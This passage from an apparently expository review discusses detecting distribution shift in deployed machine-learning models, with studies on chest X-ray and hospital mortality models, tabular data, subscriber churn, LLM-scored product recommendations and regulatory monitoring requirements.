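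The reference period also moved forward, which probably explains why the end of the wave counted as a shift too. After a few months, a monitor with a moving reference stops detecting a lasting change because the reference contains it, and it can miss a slow change altogether.

Kore and colleagues then created shifts of known size by replacing some of 4,000 X-rays with images from a single group. The monitor detected the change when patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the images, but for patients aged 65 or over it needed 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference, but the groups' starting shares account for part of it. Young adults supplied only 6% of the original images, so replacing 5% raises their share by 4.7 points. Older patients already supplied 62%, so replacing 30% raises theirs by 11.4 points. Measured by change in share, the gap is a factor of 2.4 instead of 6, and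 the rest may reflect how distinctive young people's X-rays look. Starting shares do not explain why increases in outpatients (19% of patients) were harder to detect than increases in inpatients (57%), since replacing the same number of images raises the outpatient share more.

With 500 images, the monitor never detected an increase in the proportion of men, but with 4,000 it did when men replaced 40% of the sample, a rise of about 20 points if half the patients were men initially. Roschewitz and colleagues detected most changes in sex ratio, including one of about that size, with only 250 X-rays, so the choice of encoder can matter more than the number of images.

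### Seven hospitals in Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) simulated the deployment of a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. They used records of 143,049 patients from 2010 to August 2020. To detect shift, they ran an MMD test on the model's outputs.

The researchers found no shift when they compared all pandemic admissions with earlier ones. When they moved a 14-day window forward one day at a time, they found shifts in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. Pooling several months probably diluted a brief change, just as pooling all patients dilutes a change in one subgroup.

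Other shifts were unrelated to the pandemic. Two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which measures heart damage, and the monitor detected no shift. At another hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two blood tests, BNP (for heart failure) and D-dimer (for blood clots), and the monitor detected both changes. The paper dates the BNP change to 2015 and the D-dimer change to 2018 in one passage but reverses the years in another, so it is unclear when each change began.

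The damage varied widely between groups of patients.

| Shift | Patients | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Number of BNP tests | Nervous system diseases | −0.26 |
| | Mental and neurodevelopmental disorders | −0.23 |
| Number of D-dimer tests | Digestive diseases | −0.16 |
| | Cancers and other tumours | −0.11 |
| | Circulatory diseases | −0.09 |
| Move from community to academic hospitals | Aged 65 or over | −0.05 |

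The paper's margins of error understate the uncertainty in the ranking of these groups, because they measure only the variation between five training runs with different random starts. They leave out chance differences between patients, which are large in small groups.

Subasri and colleagues also used alarms to trigger retraining. They report that during the pandemic the retrained model's AUC was 0.44 higher than an unchanged model's. It is hard to believe that this gain is typical, because the unchanged model's AUC would have to be at most 0.56, barely better than guessing.

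### Which types of shift occur

Concept shift, a change in P(Y|X), seems to cause most large losses of accuracy when a model for tabular data moves to a new place. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined 169 such moves, mostly between US states, in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. They attribute most of the loss to concept shift in 80% of these moves according to their introduction and 87% according to their results.

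To split a loss, they reweight both datasets towards inputs that are common in both places, using the density

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

With the inputs equalised in this way, any remaining difference in the model's error must come from a change in P(Y|X). They attribute the rest of the loss to covariate shift. The table shows some of their cases.

| Data | Change | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to P(Y\|X) |
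|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Income | California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% |
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

The type of shift can depend on which variables are recorded. When Liu, Wang and colleagues added people's ability to speak English to the income model, its loss in Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Before the addition, people with the same recorded traits had different incomes in the two places, which looks like concept shift. Adding the variable showed that most of the difference was a change in the inputs. A hospital that finds a concept shift might therefore fix it by recording one more variable.

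*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) later supported this explanation with evidence that hidden confounders, unrecorded variables that influence both inputs and outcome, are common in tabular benchmarks. If a confounder's distribution changes, P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) can all change at once. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) puts more emphasis on label shift. The two findings are compatible because label shift also changes P(Y|X), and the method above would count the loss from that change as concept shift.

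A monitor follows one system over time, and there is little evidence about which kinds of shift are most common in that setting. Liu, Wang and colleagues' table includes only one case over time, which was mainly a covariate shift. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) instead assumes that shifts over time in tabular data are mostly concept shifts. Liu, Wang and colleagues expect fewer concept shifts in images than in tabular data, because a photograph usually contains most of the information that determines its label.

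### Changed customers or broken records

Inputs can also change because the software that records them breaks. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. If customers listen less, more of them will probably leave. But if the software fails to match customers with their listening records, it fills in zeros, and the data show the same drop although nobody's behaviour has changed.

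Monitoring only the inputs can't distinguish these two cases, but the company may need to retrain the model in the first and repair the software in the second. Both cases also affect estimates of the model's performance. Leest and colleagues simulated both changes in real subscriber data and estimated the model's F1 score without new labels. The table shows the average error of three estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1.

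| What really changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Assuming customers changed | Assuming records changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When a software fault and a change in customers occurred together, the best estimate of performance came from assuming that it had stayed the same. Leest and colleagues propose using the software's own logs to identify the fault, then reproducing it together with the change in customers on old, labelled data. This generally improved the estimates, though the faults in their tests were simulated.

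### Recommendations and language models

In *MOSS*, Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor for live product recommendations at the retailer Target. It uses a language model to score how well recommended products fit, from 1 to 10, because clicks and sales take days to reveal a problem. Nappies and oven cleaner recommended alongside a beer got the lowest score. Over more than six months, the monitor found two confirmed defects, and the proposed fix for one of them cut the alert rate by 76% in an offline test.

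Target deliberately made this monitor less sensitive. On recommendations that people had graded, the language model caught 75% of the bad ones with its original instructions and flagged 24% of all product pairs. With the deployed instructions, it caught 58% and flagged 20%. Nesen and colleagues chose the deployed instructions partly because human reviewers could not keep up with more alerts. The two confirmed defects are therefore weak evidence of how many the monitor missed.

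Requests to language models also shift. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared real users' requests across periods, user groups and regions in 192 settings. The researchers trained 81 models on some of these requests and tested them on others. Performance fell by an average of 73%, and drops were particularly common when the test requests came from a different user group or region than the training requests. Because the researchers trained the models for the study, the 73% figure does not measure how much a commercial chatbot's performance falls.

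### Should every change raise an alarm?

Researchers disagree about whether a monitor should report every change in the inputs or only changes that harm the model's performance. Kore and colleagues want hospitals to monitor inputs as well as performance, because the labels needed to measure performance can take weeks to arrive, and a program that extracts them from doctors' notes can also be affected by the shift.

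A sample of labels can also go out of date. Suppose 10% of a model's alerts are false for men and 20% for women, and a hospital checks 90 alerts for men and 10 for women each month to match the mix of its alerts. It will find that 11% are false. If the mix reverses, 19% of all alerts will be false, but the hospital's sample will still show 11%. A monitor that compares inputs would detect the change in mix, and the hospital could then adjust its sample.

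The opposing argument is that many detectable changes do no harm. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, demonstrate this with a change that cannot affect the model's outputs. A chest X-ray model turns each image into 1,024 numbers h, and its last layer computes the outputs as Wh + b. Adding a vector v for which Wv = 0 changes h but not the outputs. A monitor on h raised an alarm in all six tests of this change, while a monitor on the outputs raised none.

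Badea and colleagues also altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them, and tested two models on each. The internal monitor detected 97% of these changes and the output monitor 52%. In the median case, about 87% of the movement in the internal numbers was in directions that do not affect the last layer's output. Changes in the outputs predicted how much the Brier score (the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome) would worsen better than changes in the internal numbers did.

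These results do not justify monitoring outputs alone, because the internal monitor best predicted losses in AUC. The choice of monitor therefore depends on which kind of harm matters. In a follow-up with two other models, the internal monitor missed six deliberate changes to the outputs, while the output monitor caught the four larger ones.

Complaints about needless alarms often cover two problems. The first is false alarms when nothing has changed, such as those the population stability index raised on small batches in Singh's simulation. Better thresholds can fix these, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave fewer than one a month on average with the same batches. The second is correct alarms about harmless changes. No threshold on the inputs can reliably remove these, because the size of a change in the inputs is a poor predictor of the damage it does.

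The consequences of an alarm about a harmless shift depend on what it triggers. If specialists respond by grading a few dozen photographs, they lose an afternoon, but if the system retrains itself, the model may get worse. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) studies models that learn continuously from a data stream. More correct alarms were correlated with higher error in 12 of 29 configurations and with lower error in only two. This correlation does not establish that the alarms caused the higher error. The analysis also counted alarms up to 200 cases *before* a shift as correct, and the result changed considerably under a different rule.

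Dolin and colleagues propose a sequence of tests that covers both the data and the model's performance. A hospital first tests for a change in the data. If it finds one, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than a set tolerance, then looks for the affected patients and collects labels from them to recalibrate the model. The sequence is meant to replace the occasional manual checks that are common now, and every step should have a stated error rate. It is weakest for concept shift, because the initial test for that already needs labels. Methods that track risk with few labels, such as that of Zhang and colleagues, could reduce the number needed. Dolin and colleagues list the shortage of labels and the search for affected subgroups among the unsolved problems.

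### What the rules ask for

Regulators require monitoring but leave its sensitivity to manufacturers and hospitals. Dolin and colleagues cite guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that calls for statistically valid monitoring of real-world performance, and a risk management framework from the standards institute NIST that also emphasises monitoring after deployment. Ardic and Dinc (2026), in *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, compare the rules for medical AI in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom:

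- The FDA lets a manufacturer agree in advance on how it may update a model. The plan links updates to monitoring, with action if performance departs from expectations.
- The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires continuous surveillance in proportion to a device's risk, and clinical follow-up where appropriate. The EU's AI Act adds duties such as record-keeping and human oversight.
- Across all three jurisdictions, Ardic and Dinc find an expectation that monitoring will cover clinically relevant subgroups.

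As the two papers describe them, none of these requirements sets a size of shift a monitor must detect, a minimum size for a subgroup or a required statistical power, so a very weak monitor could satisfy them. Suppose a manufacturer has 400 images graded each quarter, 20 of them from one subgroup, and investigates if the model gets at least five of those 20 wrong. If the subgroup's error rate rises from 10% to 15%, the chance of an alarm that quarter is only 17%.

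Credit scoring customarily uses a threshold of 0.2 on the population stability index to flag a shift, but this is only an industry rule of thumb. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) raises it to 0.25 for credit. For normally distributed scores, an index of 0.25 corresponds to every score moving by about half a standard deviation. A threshold this high can miss even large shifts in small subgroups. If 5% of applicants have scores distributed like everyone else's and a fault moves them all into the top tenth, the index rises only to 0.019 with ten equally populated bins.

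US manufacturers must also report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions involving their medical devices. Babic and colleagues examined the 943 such reports linked to 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, which may reflect who reports more than which devices fail. The form has categories for malfunction, injury and death, which do not fit gradual shifts or poor performance in one group of patients well. Shifts that nobody notices go unreported, so the number of reports cannot show how often models fail. All of the reports also lack the location of the event, and 32% lack its date.
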